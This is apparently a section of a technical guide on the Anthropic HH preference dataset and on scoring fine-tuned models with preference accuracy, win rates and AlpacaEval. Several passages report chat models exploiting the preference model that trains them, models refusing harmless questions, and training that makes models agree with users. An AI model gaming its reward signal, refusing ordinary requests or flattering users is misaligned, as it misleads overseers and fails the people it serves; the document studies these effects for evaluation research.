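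Chehbouni and colleagues argue that other researchers have lost sight of this distinction. They surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing the original study, as ranked by Google Scholar. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for methods of learning from preferences, or cited the study as background. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually presenting it as a consequence of making models safe rather than a possible result of poor data or oversimplified goals. The ranking favours well-cited papers, so the survey may not represent everyone who uses the dataset. Still, the criticism seems fair, because refusing a harmless question that mentions an ethnic group doesn't protect anyone.

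### Bias, truthfulness and privacy after training

Crowdworkers judged harmlessness in the dataset by their own standards, and their judgments may not cover other qualities that people want from a model. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured five of these qualities. They fine-tuned Llama-7B and three Pythia models on the chosen replies from about 100,000 HH pairs, then applied either reinforcement learning or DPO. The table shows average changes from the original models, as relative percentages.

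| Quality | How they tested it | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Asking whether a morally wrong act is against human morality | 31% improvement |
| Stereotypical bias | Asking whether the model agrees with a stereotype | 150% more bias |
| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | 25% lower accuracy |
| Privacy | Asking for details that the user had said were private | 12% more leakage |
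| Toxicity | Having the model continue sentences likely to provoke toxic text | Almost none |

The first two results may both have arisen because the models became more inclined to say "yes". That was always the correct answer in the ethics test, where every act was wrong, and always the biased answer in the bias test, so this change alone would make a model seem both more ethical and more prejudiced. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the bias result, that the helpfulness data encourage models to agree with users. Including harmless acts in the ethics test would help show whether the models had become better at recognizing wrong acts or just more inclined to say "yes".

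The labels may have caused little of the damage. Most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness appeared after the first step, in which the models imitated the chosen replies and never saw the rejected ones. Bai and colleagues skipped that step and found that training on their data improved large models' results on the same truthfulness test. But their models had up to 52 billion parameters, while those of Li and colleagues had at most 7 billion, so skipping the step may not fully explain the different results. The comparison still gives developers another reason to be wary of imitating the chosen replies.

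The toxicity result fits this pattern. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the chosen replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen replies made the models slightly more toxic, and preference training, which taught them to favor the chosen replies over the rejected ones, then reduced toxicity by about the same amount. Most of the increase in privacy leakage, by contrast, came from the preference training.

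### Cleaned and relabelled versions

One way to deal with the many doubtful pairs is to remove them or swap their labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods of doing this on four datasets, including HH. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version and compared its answers with those of the same model trained on the original data. GPT-4o judged the answers to 200 prompts, and a separate preference model also scored the answers. The table shows some of their HH results.

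| Treatment of the HH data | Wins or ties against no cleaning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – | 6.00 |
| Remove pairs whose labels most of six preference models reject | 70.5% | 7.29 |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 69.5% | 7.01 |
| Remove pairs whose labels GPT-4o rejects | 49.0% | 6.11 |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 57.0% | 5.77 |
| Remove pairs that preference models trained on the same data rank worst | 68.0% | 6.33 |
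| Swap the labels of those pairs | 52.0% | 5.25 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 76.0% | 6.72 |

Ties count in favour of the cleaned version, so two equally good models would score above 50%. With 200 prompts, a difference of a few points is also weak evidence. Even so, removing the pairs that a majority of six preference models reject seems to help, and Yeh and Li found the same on the other three datasets.

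Removing pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. If both replies are harmful, or the prompt is too vague to answer well, swapping the labels leaves a bad pair in the data. The one exception in the HH results was for pairs where all six preference models disagreed with the label. Swapping those labels gave a higher average score (6.84) than removing the pairs (6.28), perhaps because unanimous disagreement more often indicates a real mistake.

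The evidence on swapping labels is mixed, however. *RLTHF* reports a net benefit from swapping the 25% of labels that conflicted with its preference model, and treats the swapped labels as correct in all its experiments. Yeh and Li did much the same with the average of eight preference models, and the score fell from 6.00 to 5.25. Removing pairs is therefore safer than swapping their labels.

A better chat model is also weak evidence that cleaning found the mislabeled pairs. The highest win-or-tie rate in the table came from keeping complex prompts, a method that doesn't use the labels. Yeh and Li say that the best share of pairs to remove is between 20% and 30%, which matches earlier estimates of the label noise. They varied the share for two methods, and only one had a clear peak on the HH dataset. Its win-or-tie rate was 73% after removing 30% of the pairs and 66% after removing 20% or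 40%. The other method's rates for the same three shares were between 66% and 68%. Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody has verified labels for counting the errors that a cleaning method finds or misses.

Only the training data should be cleaned. If a preference model is used to remove every test pair it gets wrong, it will score 100% on the rest. Less extreme filtering also inflates scores, but by less, because similar preference models are likely to get the same pairs wrong.

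Another approach is to replace the chosen replies with better ones, as in HH-Golden, a modified version of the dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a study of training on noisy preferences, used both HH-Golden and the original. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* reports that GPT-4 wrote the replacements and that HH-Golden has 42,500 training and 2,310 test examples. These counts almost match those of the HH dataset's harmless base part, so HH-Golden probably comes from there.

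HH-Golden supplies good answers to harmful requests, which the harmlessness data most lack. But its "chosen" labels no longer record what a crowdworker preferred. A model may be able to rank the pairs just by recognising GPT-4's style, so preference accuracy on HH-Golden isn't comparable with accuracy on the original dataset.

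## Scoring a fine-tuned model on the dataset

Researchers score models on the HH dataset in three ways. They test whether a model ranks the dataset's replies as the crowdworkers did, ask a judge to compare the model's replies with the dataset's chosen ones, or score the model's replies with a separate preference model. A model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

### Preference accuracy

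A preference model that guesses gets a preference accuracy of 50%, and wrong labels keep the best achievable score well below 100%. Accuracy also depends on how much data the model was trained on. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an open-source training library, reports that accuracy on helpfulness test pairs rose by roughly 1.8% for every 10,000 training pairs. A small gain over an older result may therefore come from extra data rather than a better method.

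Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the score difference, and that size matters if the scores will later be used as a training signal. Bai and colleagues therefore also checked calibration. A calibrated preference model that scores one reply a point above another should be right 73% of the time. Their models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on both collections were slightly underconfident.

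A chat model trained with DPO has no separate score output, but its probabilities imply a score, called the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This is the earlier DPO formula without the term that cancels within a pair. The developer adds up the log probabilities of each reply's tokens under the trained model and under the reference model, which gives four numbers per pair. The model ranks the pair correctly if

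log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen) > log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)

β is positive and multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it affects the size of the rewards but not the accuracy. Before DPO, the model being trained is identical to the reference model and every implicit reward is zero, so there is no meaningful starting accuracy to compare with the trained model's.

Some papers instead report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider this more relevant in practice, because users receive replies from the trained model and not from its ratio to a reference model. The two measures can disagree about the same pair, as in this invented example:

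| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability, reference model | −60 | −50 |
| Log probability, trained model | −57 | −52 |
| Change | +3 | −2 |
| Implicit reward, with β = 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The model ranks this pair correctly by implicit reward, because training raised the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. It still gets the pair wrong by ranking accuracy, because the rejected reply remains about 150 times more likely than the chosen one.

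Chen and colleagues found that well-known preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, had ranking accuracies below 60% on HH and other common datasets. Length contributes to this, since a longer reply has more tokens and so usually a lower total probability. DPO also rarely reverses a ranking. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH, and at its lowest validation loss it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

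They also derived how low the loss must go. Let c be the log of the factor by which the reference model favours the rejected reply. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most

log(1 + exp(−βc))

Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In the example above, c is 10, so the loss has to fall to 0.31 for the model to rank the pair correctly, but it has only reached 0.47. If c were 30, the loss would have to fall to 0.05. DPO can therefore learn a good deal from the labels and still have a low ranking accuracy, so a paper that reports "accuracy on HH" for a DPO model needs to specify which measure it used.

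### Why better ranking need not mean better replies

Both measures use replies that other models wrote, including some that the tested model would almost never produce. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects to accuracy on fixed pairs for this reason, and argues that a measure of a chat model should account for how likely the model is to write each reply.

DPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes in probability. Suppose training makes the chosen reply 20 times less likely and the rejected reply 400 times less likely. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are about −0.3 and −0.6, so the model ranks the pair correctly. But the probability that both replies lost has gone to other replies that nobody has compared. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both replies.

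In their own experiment, they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH with DPO and measured its ranking accuracy and win rate at various points during training. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge determined the win rate from 500 replies to training prompts. Both measures rose at first, but as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have continued training. This is good evidence that ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge, but a single model trained on a single dataset can't show when they will diverge for other models or datasets.

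*Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (Huang and Galatolo, 2026) reports a similar mismatch with the training loss. It compares two ways of applying DPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B without backpropagation, the memory-intensive calculation that normally determines each update. The older method, MeZO, reached slightly lower losses at some steps, but the judge preferred the new method's replies on 40.8% of HH test prompts and MeZO's on 27.2%, with ties on the rest.

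Preference accuracy is a suitable test for a preference model, which is meant to rank replies. For a chat model, it mainly checks whether preference training has had the intended effect on the pairs.

### Comparing new replies with the chosen ones

In the second procedure, the model writes a reply to each held-out prompt in the dataset, and a judge compares it with the dataset's chosen reply, which serves as the baseline. A win rate of 50% means that the judge picks the model's replies as often as the baseline replies.

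Rafailov and colleagues used this procedure in their 2023 DPO paper. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, on the chosen replies and then applied DPO. They tested it only on prompts with a single human message. GPT-4 was shown the new reply and the chosen reply in random order and judged which was more helpful.

They compared DPO with several alternatives:

- the base model, with two example conversations in its prompt
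- the model fine-tuned on the chosen replies, without DPO
- "best of 128", which takes 128 replies from that fine-tuned model and keeps the one that a preference model scores highest
- a publicly available model trained on HH with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF

DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat the chosen replies, and it matched or beat best of 128. The researchers could not find a prompt or sampling temperature at which the PPO model beat the base model, so they used best of 128 as a rough substitute for good reinforcement learning. The HH experiment therefore gives little evidence about how DPO compares with a well-tuned PPO model.

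Rafailov and colleagues plotted their HH win rates without listing the numbers. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) gives numbers for a similar test, also with Pythia-2.8B and a GPT-4 judge. Its method, value gradient flow, uses the gradients of a preference model to move replies towards higher scores.

| Method | Win rate against the chosen replies |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen replies | 46.2% |
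| PPO | 45.5% |
| Best of N | 49.0% |
| DPO | 51.5% |
| Value gradient flow | 59.0% |

The ranking of DPO, best of N and supervised fine-tuning fits the 2023 result, though gaps of two or three points may be partly noise.

Beating the chosen replies was a reasonable goal for a small model in 2023, but it is now easy because most of them came from 2022 models. In the table, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate them won 46% of the time. A 2026 chat model would probably beat most of them before any training on HH, so its win rate would have little room to improve. Some researchers now collect better replies to the same prompts. For example, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used GPT-5.1 demonstrations in its main HH study.

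A more informative baseline is the model before the training step being tested. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, OPT-13B trained with DPO on the human labels had a win rate of only 43.9% on HH against its own supervised fine-tuned version. Unless there were many ties, GPT-4 picked the replies of the model without DPO more often. Comparing the DPO model only with the dataset's chosen replies could have hidden this.

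### The judge's question and the treatment of ties

Papers that use HH prompts also ask the judge different questions. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), like the DPO paper, asks which reply is more helpful. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) asks which is more "helpful and harmless". If a prompt asks how to break into a house, the first question could favour detailed instructions and the second could favour a refusal. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) mixes the two questions. It asks the judge to explain which reply is more helpful and then to name the one that is more helpful and harmless.

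Small changes in the question given to GPT-4 can affect the score. In a separate experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare DPO with PPO using two versions of the question. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when concision was also a criterion. Human raters preferred them 58% of the time. The researchers found that the simpler question led GPT-4 to favour longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Their HH question doesn't mention concision either, and they didn't have people check the HH results.

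The treatment of ties can change a headline figure even more. Huang and Galatolo had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct judge replies to 500 HH test prompts, showing each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties. Against the supervised fine-tuned model, ordinary DPO won 26.6% of comparisons, tied 55.0% and lost 18.4%. Papers could report that result in any of these ways:

| Way of counting | Result for DPO |
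|---|---|
| Wins only | 26.6% |
| Wins plus half of ties | 54.1% |
| Wins as a share of comparisons without a tie | 59.1% |
| Wins or ties | 81.6% |
| 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons | 1.08 |

The last formula is the "win-score" from *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. Two equally good models score 1 on it. These figures are all correct, but readers need all three shares to compare them across papers.

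### Rating each reply separately

Raters can also avoid the weak baseline by rating each reply on its own. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford evaluation, did this with seven sets of prompts, two of them from Anthropic's helpfulness and red-team data. Four chat models answered the prompts. GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and paid workers from two platforms, MTurk and Scale, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness.

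The raters agreed only moderately about individual answers. Correlations between pairs of raters, over all five criteria, ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.66 with those of the MTurk workers and 0.56 with those of the Scale workers. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the ratings within each set of prompts, these correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. A judge like GPT-4 can therefore estimate an average fairly well but be unreliable about a particular reply. The two language models' ratings agreed most closely with people's on harmlessness and completeness. The models gave lower scores than people did for conciseness, and gave most answers full marks for understandability.

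These correlations cover all seven sets, so agreement on the Anthropic prompts alone may differ. Stanford NLP's directory of the runs (2024) lists 32 on the Anthropic prompts, one for each combination of prompt set, chat model and rater. Zhang and colleagues released the raw ratings, so other researchers could calculate the agreement for each set separately. Another weakness of the method is that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were among the models tested and so rated their own answers.

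### Scoring new replies with a preference model

A preference model can also score the replies. The developer generates replies to the same held-out prompts before and after fine-tuning, scores them all with the preference model, and compares the averages. This is inexpensive and repeatable, but scores are meaningful only relative to other scores from the same preference model.

A difference in average scores doesn't convert directly into a win rate. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score by 6 points on a third of the prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the others, for an average gain of 1.33 points. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gain of 1.33 points on every prompt would give an expected win rate of 79%, but here the expected win rate is only 51% because the new model is worse on most prompts. How often the new reply scores higher is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

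The most serious failure occurs when the chat model learns to exploit the preference model that supplies its training signal. To detect this, Bai and colleagues split the comparison pairs in half and trained a preference model on each half. One supplied the training signal, and both scored the chat model's replies. The two scores moved apart as training went on, and the gap is an estimate of how much of the apparent improvement depends on the particular pairs used to train the first preference model. Larger preference models were harder to exploit. When Bai and colleagues trained small chat models against equally small preference models, a 52-billion-parameter preference model eventually gave the replies poor scores.

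The held-out preference model is an imperfect check. Random labelling mistakes differ between the halves, but both preference models can learn a bias found throughout the data, such as favouring confident false answers. The gap between their scores would then understate the problem, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same way. They also had crowdworkers compare versions of a chat model from different points in training. The workers' choices showed a clear improvement, but it did not match the preference models' predictions.

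It also helps to report how far training has moved the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Bai and colleagues found that, for much of training, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. A large gain at a very high divergence deserves more suspicion, because the preference model is then scoring replies unlike those it was trained on.

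A different kind of evaluator is a stronger check on gains in preference-model scores than a second preference model trained on similar data. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4 for this check, comparing replies to 300 prompts. On average, the new method won or tied about 67% to 70% of the time against each of three alternatives. This is some evidence of real improvement, though ties count in the method's favour.

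### Replies get longer during training

The chosen replies in the HH dataset average 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of only 5%. Yet Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO on this data produced models whose replies were about twice as long as those in the dataset. They trained Pythia 2.8B with three values of β and sampled 256 replies from each model. A lower β lets the model move more freely away from its reference, and replies got longer as β decreased.

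Park and colleagues found little or no relationship between length and implicit reward on the dataset's own replies, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on replies the trained models wrote. Testing the models on held-out pairs would not have revealed this relationship.

Longer replies can also raise a win rate. In one run, the replies became almost twice as long as those of the supervised fine-tuned model within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the training data). The win rate against the chosen replies peaked at that point, though the replies kept getting longer. Park and colleagues suspect that much of the early gain came from GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

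They then changed the training objective to discourage length. To the difference between the two implicit rewards, their version of DPO adds

α × (length of chosen reply − length of rejected reply)

where α sets the strength of the correction. The model then learns less from pairs in which the chosen reply is longer, and more from pairs in which it is shorter. With this change, replies grew only slightly and the win rate rose steadily over two epochs. The final model had a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO model, with replies almost half as long. So at least some of the improvement available from the HH data doesn't require longer replies.

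AlpacaEval has a standard regression to correct for length, but comparisons on HH do not. Huang and Galatolo, for example, limited every model to 512 new tokens, which prevents very long replies but doesn't make the lengths equal. The problem is worse when the baseline is the chosen replies. A recent chat model may write several hundred tokens where the chosen reply has 80, so nearly every comparison is between a long answer and a short one.

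At a minimum, developers should report the average length of both sets of replies. They can also compare training runs whose replies have similar average lengths, as Park and colleagues did. On HH, the length-corrected models had win rates close to 20% higher than an ordinary DPO model with replies of about the same length.

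## Running AlpacaEval and computing a win rate

Papers that compare replies to HH prompts each choose their own prompts, baseline, judge and way of counting ties. The AlpacaEval software package has defaults for all of these. A developer supplies a file of the model's answers, and the package returns the raw and length-controlled (LC) win rates. According to its documentation, judging takes less than three minutes and costs less than $10.

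### One run, step by step

1. The developer has the model answer 805 fixed prompts, each a single message with no follow-up, and saves every answer next to its prompt.
2. The package pairs each answer with the baseline's stored answer to the same prompt. In version 2.0, the current one, the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo, specifically the preview model gpt-4-1106-preview.
3. If the judge has already compared these two answers in an earlier run, the package reuses that verdict.
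4. Otherwise it puts the two answers in random order, because judges tend to prefer the answer they see first.
5. The judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, receives the prompt and both answers and names the better one with a single token.
6. The package reads how probable each of the two possible tokens was and stores the result as a number between 1 and 2.
7. It subtracts 1 from each stored number and averages over all the prompts.

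Step 6 works because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 90% to the token for the evaluated model's answer and 10% to the token for the baseline's answer. The package stores 1.9, and the evaluated model gets 0.9 of a win. If the probabilities are nearly equal, at 52% and 48%, it gets 0.52 of a win. When the two answers are identical, each side gets half a win.

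The random order in step 4 depends only on the text of the prompt, so any two models being evaluated have their answers in the same position for a given prompt. This makes the comparison between them fairer. The judge sees each pair of answers in only one order, so position may affect the verdict on a single prompt, but the advantage should fall about equally on both sides over 805 prompts.

The table shows the calculation for an invented run with five prompts.

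| Prompt | Stored number | Probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model | Counted as a plain win or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | Win |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Loss |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Win |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Loss |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | Loss |
| Average | 1.44 | 0.44 | 40% wins |

The raw win rate is 44%, although the model won only two prompts out of five. In version 2.0, the raw win rate is an average probability, so it can differ from the share of prompts won.

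The documentation contradicts itself about which answer the stored number favours, which matters to anyone who analyses the saved file directly. In the file, output 1 is the baseline's answer and output 2 is the evaluated model's. According to one sentence, a number close to 2 means that the judge prefers output 2. According to another, the number minus one is the probability that the judge prefers output 1 in version 2.0. Under the second description, the model in the example would have a win rate of 56%.

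The documentation defines the win rate as the average of the stored numbers minus one, so a number close to 2 must favour the evaluated model. Its sample record fits this, pairing a stored 1.0 with an explanation that praises the baseline's answer. Checking a few prompts where one answer is plainly bad is still sensible. Counting the stored numbers also helps, because the package leaves a value missing when it can't interpret the judge's response.

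### Where the 805 prompts come from

Dubois and colleagues assembled the prompts for AlpacaFarm from five public collections. They wanted prompts like those people had typed into a public demo of Alpaca, Stanford's early chat model, but couldn't release the originals for privacy reasons, so they looked for a mixture of public prompts that would rank models the same way. Models' win rates on the mixture and on the demo prompts were closely correlated (R² = 0.97).

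The example prompts in the table, shortened here, are from the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

| Source | Prompts | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct test set | 252 | 31% | Prove a statement about x from a given condition |
| Open Assistant | 188 | 23% | Implement the Timsort algorithm in Lean 4 |
| Koala test set | 156 | 19% | What do self-sufficient living spaces need? |
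| HH dataset, helpfulness test data | 129 | 16% | How do you get water in the desert? |
| Vicuna test set | 80 | 10% | Describe daily life as a colonist on Mars |

AlpacaEval keeps the same 805 prompts but joins the instruction and input text into one message where they were separate. This affects about a quarter of the prompts, all from Self-Instruct.

Most prompts are short. They average 165 characters and range from 12 to 1,917, according to *AlpacaEval2.0*, the documentation for EvalScope, another evaluation tool that uses the same set. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a DPO variant, notes that the test does not directly cover tool use, consistency over several turns, strict adherence to constraints or factual accuracy in specialist fields. AlpacaEval's developers acknowledge that simple prompts probably make the best models look more similar to weaker ones than they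 are.

Self-Instruct is the largest source of prompts, but it may be the least useful. When the developers tested how well 80 prompts from each source could separate models of different quality, the Self-Instruct prompts did worst, and the developers suggested that they could be dropped. That analysis used version 1.0, and nobody has updated it for version 2.0.

### What the HH prompts mean for a model trained on HH

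The 129 HH prompts come from the helpfulness test data, so they should not be in the HH training files. A model trained on those files has still been trained on similar requests, many of them probably from the same small group of crowdworkers. If the developer also used the test files for training, the model was trained on the prompts themselves.

The benefit is probably small, because a model that had memorised the dataset's 2022 replies would gain little in a comparison with GPT-4 Turbo. The HH prompts also make up only 16% of the set, so a gain of 10 percentage points on them alone would raise the overall win rate by 1.6 points. But reported improvements can be that small. In experiments by He and colleagues, DPO raised the raw win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 32.2% to 33.7%.

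Checking for overlap takes little work:

- Extract every user message from the training data, put it in lower case and remove punctuation and extra spaces. Do the same with all 805 prompts, because training data may also include Open Assistant or Self-Instruct, and look for exact matches.
- For each prompt without an exact match, find the most similar training message and read the closest cases. Automatic checks that look for long shared runs of words will miss many of them, since a question like the one about water in the desert has only eight words.
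- Calculate the raw win rate separately for the 129 HH prompts and the other 676, before and after training. The saved files label each prompt with its source, so this needs no new verdicts from the judge.

For example, suppose training raises a model's win rate from 20% to 30% on the HH prompts and from 20% to 21% on the rest. The overall win rate rises from 20% to 22.4%. Two thirds of that improvement comes from the HH prompts, and the only evidence that the model has become better at following instructions in general is the gain of one percentage point on the other prompts.

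All 129 prompts come from the helpfulness data, so AlpacaEval can't show whether harmlessness training worked. It may show one side effect, because a model that starts refusing ordinary requests will lose those comparisons.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

Version 2.0 uses the same prompts as version 1.0 but changes nearly everything else.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | GPT-4 Turbo |
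| Judge | GPT-4, which ranks the two answers | GPT-4 Turbo, which names one answer in a single token |
| Verdict | Win, loss or tie | Probability between 0 and 1 |

The developers wanted a harder baseline and a cheaper judge. They were surprised to find that using single-token verdicts and probabilities also reduced the judge's bias towards long answers.

Some models have scores in both versions. In the table, the version 2.0 scores for GPT-4 and Alpaca-7B are from Dubois and colleagues, who introduced length control. The other three are from a copy of the leaderboard in *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page by the software company Klu.

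| Model | Raw win rate, version 1.0 | Raw win rate, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Claude | 88.4% | 17.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |
| text-davinci-001 | 15.2% | 2.8% |

A model that scored 25% on AlpacaEval could therefore be slightly worse than Alpaca-7B, if the score is from version 1.0, or slightly better than GPT-4, if it is from version 2.0. Version 1.0 also separates strong models poorly because their scores are all close to 100%, while version 2.0 has the same problem with weak models, whose scores are close to zero. For example, Alpaca-7B and text-davinci-001 score almost the same in version 2.0.

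No simple formula converts one version's score into the other's. If only the baseline's strength had changed, the Bradley–Terry rule would lower every model's log odds of winning by the same amount. Alpaca-7B fell from 26.5% to 2.6%, a drop of 2.6 in log odds. The same drop would take GPT-4 from 95.3% to about 60%, but it scores 23.6% in version 2.0. The judge and the counting method also changed, and a win rate averages over prompts on which the two baselines have different strengths.

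Changing the judge alone can alter the conclusion. The older documentation of *AlpacaEval* has a table of version 1.0 scores from three judges, all with text-davinci-003 as the baseline. The table includes an AlpacaFarm model that the Stanford group trained with PPO on human preferences.

| Evaluated model | GPT-4 as judge | Claude as judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 77.0% | 73.8% |
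| AlpacaFarm PPO model | 41.2% | 46.5% | 60.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 32.3% | 45.2% |

A less consistent judge would produce part of this pattern, because random errors pull every score towards 50%. But they can't push a score past 50%, so they don't explain why the PPO model loses to the baseline when GPT-4 is the judge and wins when ChatGPT is. The two judges must have different preferences.

### How well the judge matches human choices

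AlpacaEval's developers tested their judges on about 650 examples. Each example had a prompt, two answers, and four crowdworkers' choices between those answers. The developers measured agreement among the workers by comparing each worker's choice with the majority of the other three and averaging the results. They calculated each judge's agreement in the same way.

| Who or what chooses | Agreement with the majority |
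|---|---|
| GPT-4, the version 1.0 judge | 69.2% |
| One crowdworker | 65.7% |
| A rule that always picks the longer answer | 62.2% |

Random choices would score 50%. As with the HH labels, even a perfect judge would score below 100% because the workers make mistakes. If the workers are equally skilled and err independently, agreement of 65.7% implies that one worker is right about 74% of the time and a majority of three about 83% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore score at most about 83%.

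GPT-4 does better than a single worker mainly because it is more consistent. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of its other verdicts on the same pair about 15% of the time, while a single worker differed from the majority of the other workers 34% of the time. Asking GPT-4 repeatedly would not help much, because its most frequent verdict over four attempts matched the workers' most frequent choice 71.6% of the time, only slightly more often than a single verdict did. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from systematic differences between GPT-4's preferences and the workers'.

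The length rule comes within seven points of GPT-4 without using the content of either answer, but it is much worse at ranking models. On nine models, the Spearman correlation with the workers' ranking was 0.97 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for the length rule. The developers warn that nine models are too few for a reliable correlation, but a larger test on 22 models and about 18,000 human choices also gave a high correlation for GPT-4 (a Pearson correlation of 0.94 between win rates). As in HELM Instruct, errors in judging single answers partly cancel out in the averages, unless they consistently favour some models.

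This validation has several gaps. The most serious is that the developers' results table has no row under the version 2.0 judge's name, although the developers introduce the table as including that judge. Another judge's name appears twice, with different results. One of those rows lists 228 seconds per 1,000 examples and the other lists 1,989. The shorter time would be expected of a judge that outputs a single token. If that row belongs to the version 2.0 judge, its agreement with the majority is 65.7%, the same as a single worker's and lower than that of the judge it replaced, and its correlation with the workers' ranking of the nine models is 0.78.

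The examples also differ from those in a current run. They compare models from AlpacaFarm, whose answers were limited to 300 tokens, with text-davinci-003, so they provide little evidence about how well the judge compares two long answers from much stronger models.

Agreement with the workers also doesn't show that the judge can identify correct answers. The 16 workers were those of 34 candidates who had agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of the pairs in a qualification test. The developers found that even these workers tended to favour style, such as length and lists, over factual accuracy. They also acknowledge that measuring agreement with the workers doesn't establish whether comparing every model with one baseline is a good way to evaluate models.

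The validation therefore supports using the version 1.0 judge to predict which of two fairly simple answers a small group of crowdworkers would choose, and to rank models that differ clearly. AlpacaEval's developers recommend collecting some choices from a product's users to check whether the judge reflects those users' preferences.

### Settings that change the score

A win rate describes a model together with the settings used to generate and judge its answers.

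**Chat template.** Errors in the special markers around each message can make a model's answers worse. SimPO's developers, who designed it as an alternative to DPO, found that an updated version of Llama 3's tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, sometimes put two start markers at the beginning of a prompt instead of one. They warn that this can affect evaluation results. Developers should also report any system prompt. The evaluation library Oumi, for example, can add a sentence telling the model that it is about to receive an instruction, but leaves it out by default.

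**Decoding.** *RainbowPO* (2024), another study of preference training, reports a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1 for all its models. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens, and at 0.1 it usually leaves only one. The answers were therefore nearly deterministic, although a temperature of 0.7 alone would suggest more randomness.

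A low maximum length cuts answers off in the middle. AlpacaEval raised AlpacaFarm's limit from 300 tokens to 2,000, including for the baseline's answers, so its developers consider results from the two incompatible. *RainbowPO* allowed 4,096 tokens. The number of answers that reached the limit is worth reporting.

Developers should choose the judge explicitly, because the documentation is inconsistent about the default. The official version 2.0 leaderboard uses weighted_alpaca_eval_gpt4_turbo, but the command-line help and one of the sample commands use alpaca_eval_gpt4_turbo_fn, so a developer who copies that command won't be using the leaderboard's judge. According to Klu, the package added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, and its scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard either. New runs may need a different judge because the leaderboard's judge runs on gpt-4-1106-preview,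 which a forum post titled *Deprecation notice* lists for shutdown in October 2026.

**Package version.** Updates have changed how the package computes its results. According to tatsu-lab's *Releases*, the official list of changes, version 0.5.0 introduced AlpacaEval 2.0 and its probability-weighted win rates, and version 0.6 added length correction. Version 0.6.2 fixed a bug by returning to gpt-4-1106-preview, which suggests that some earlier installations used another model. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a third-party summary of the SimPO code, recommends exactly version 0.6.2 for reproducing that project's AlpacaEval results.

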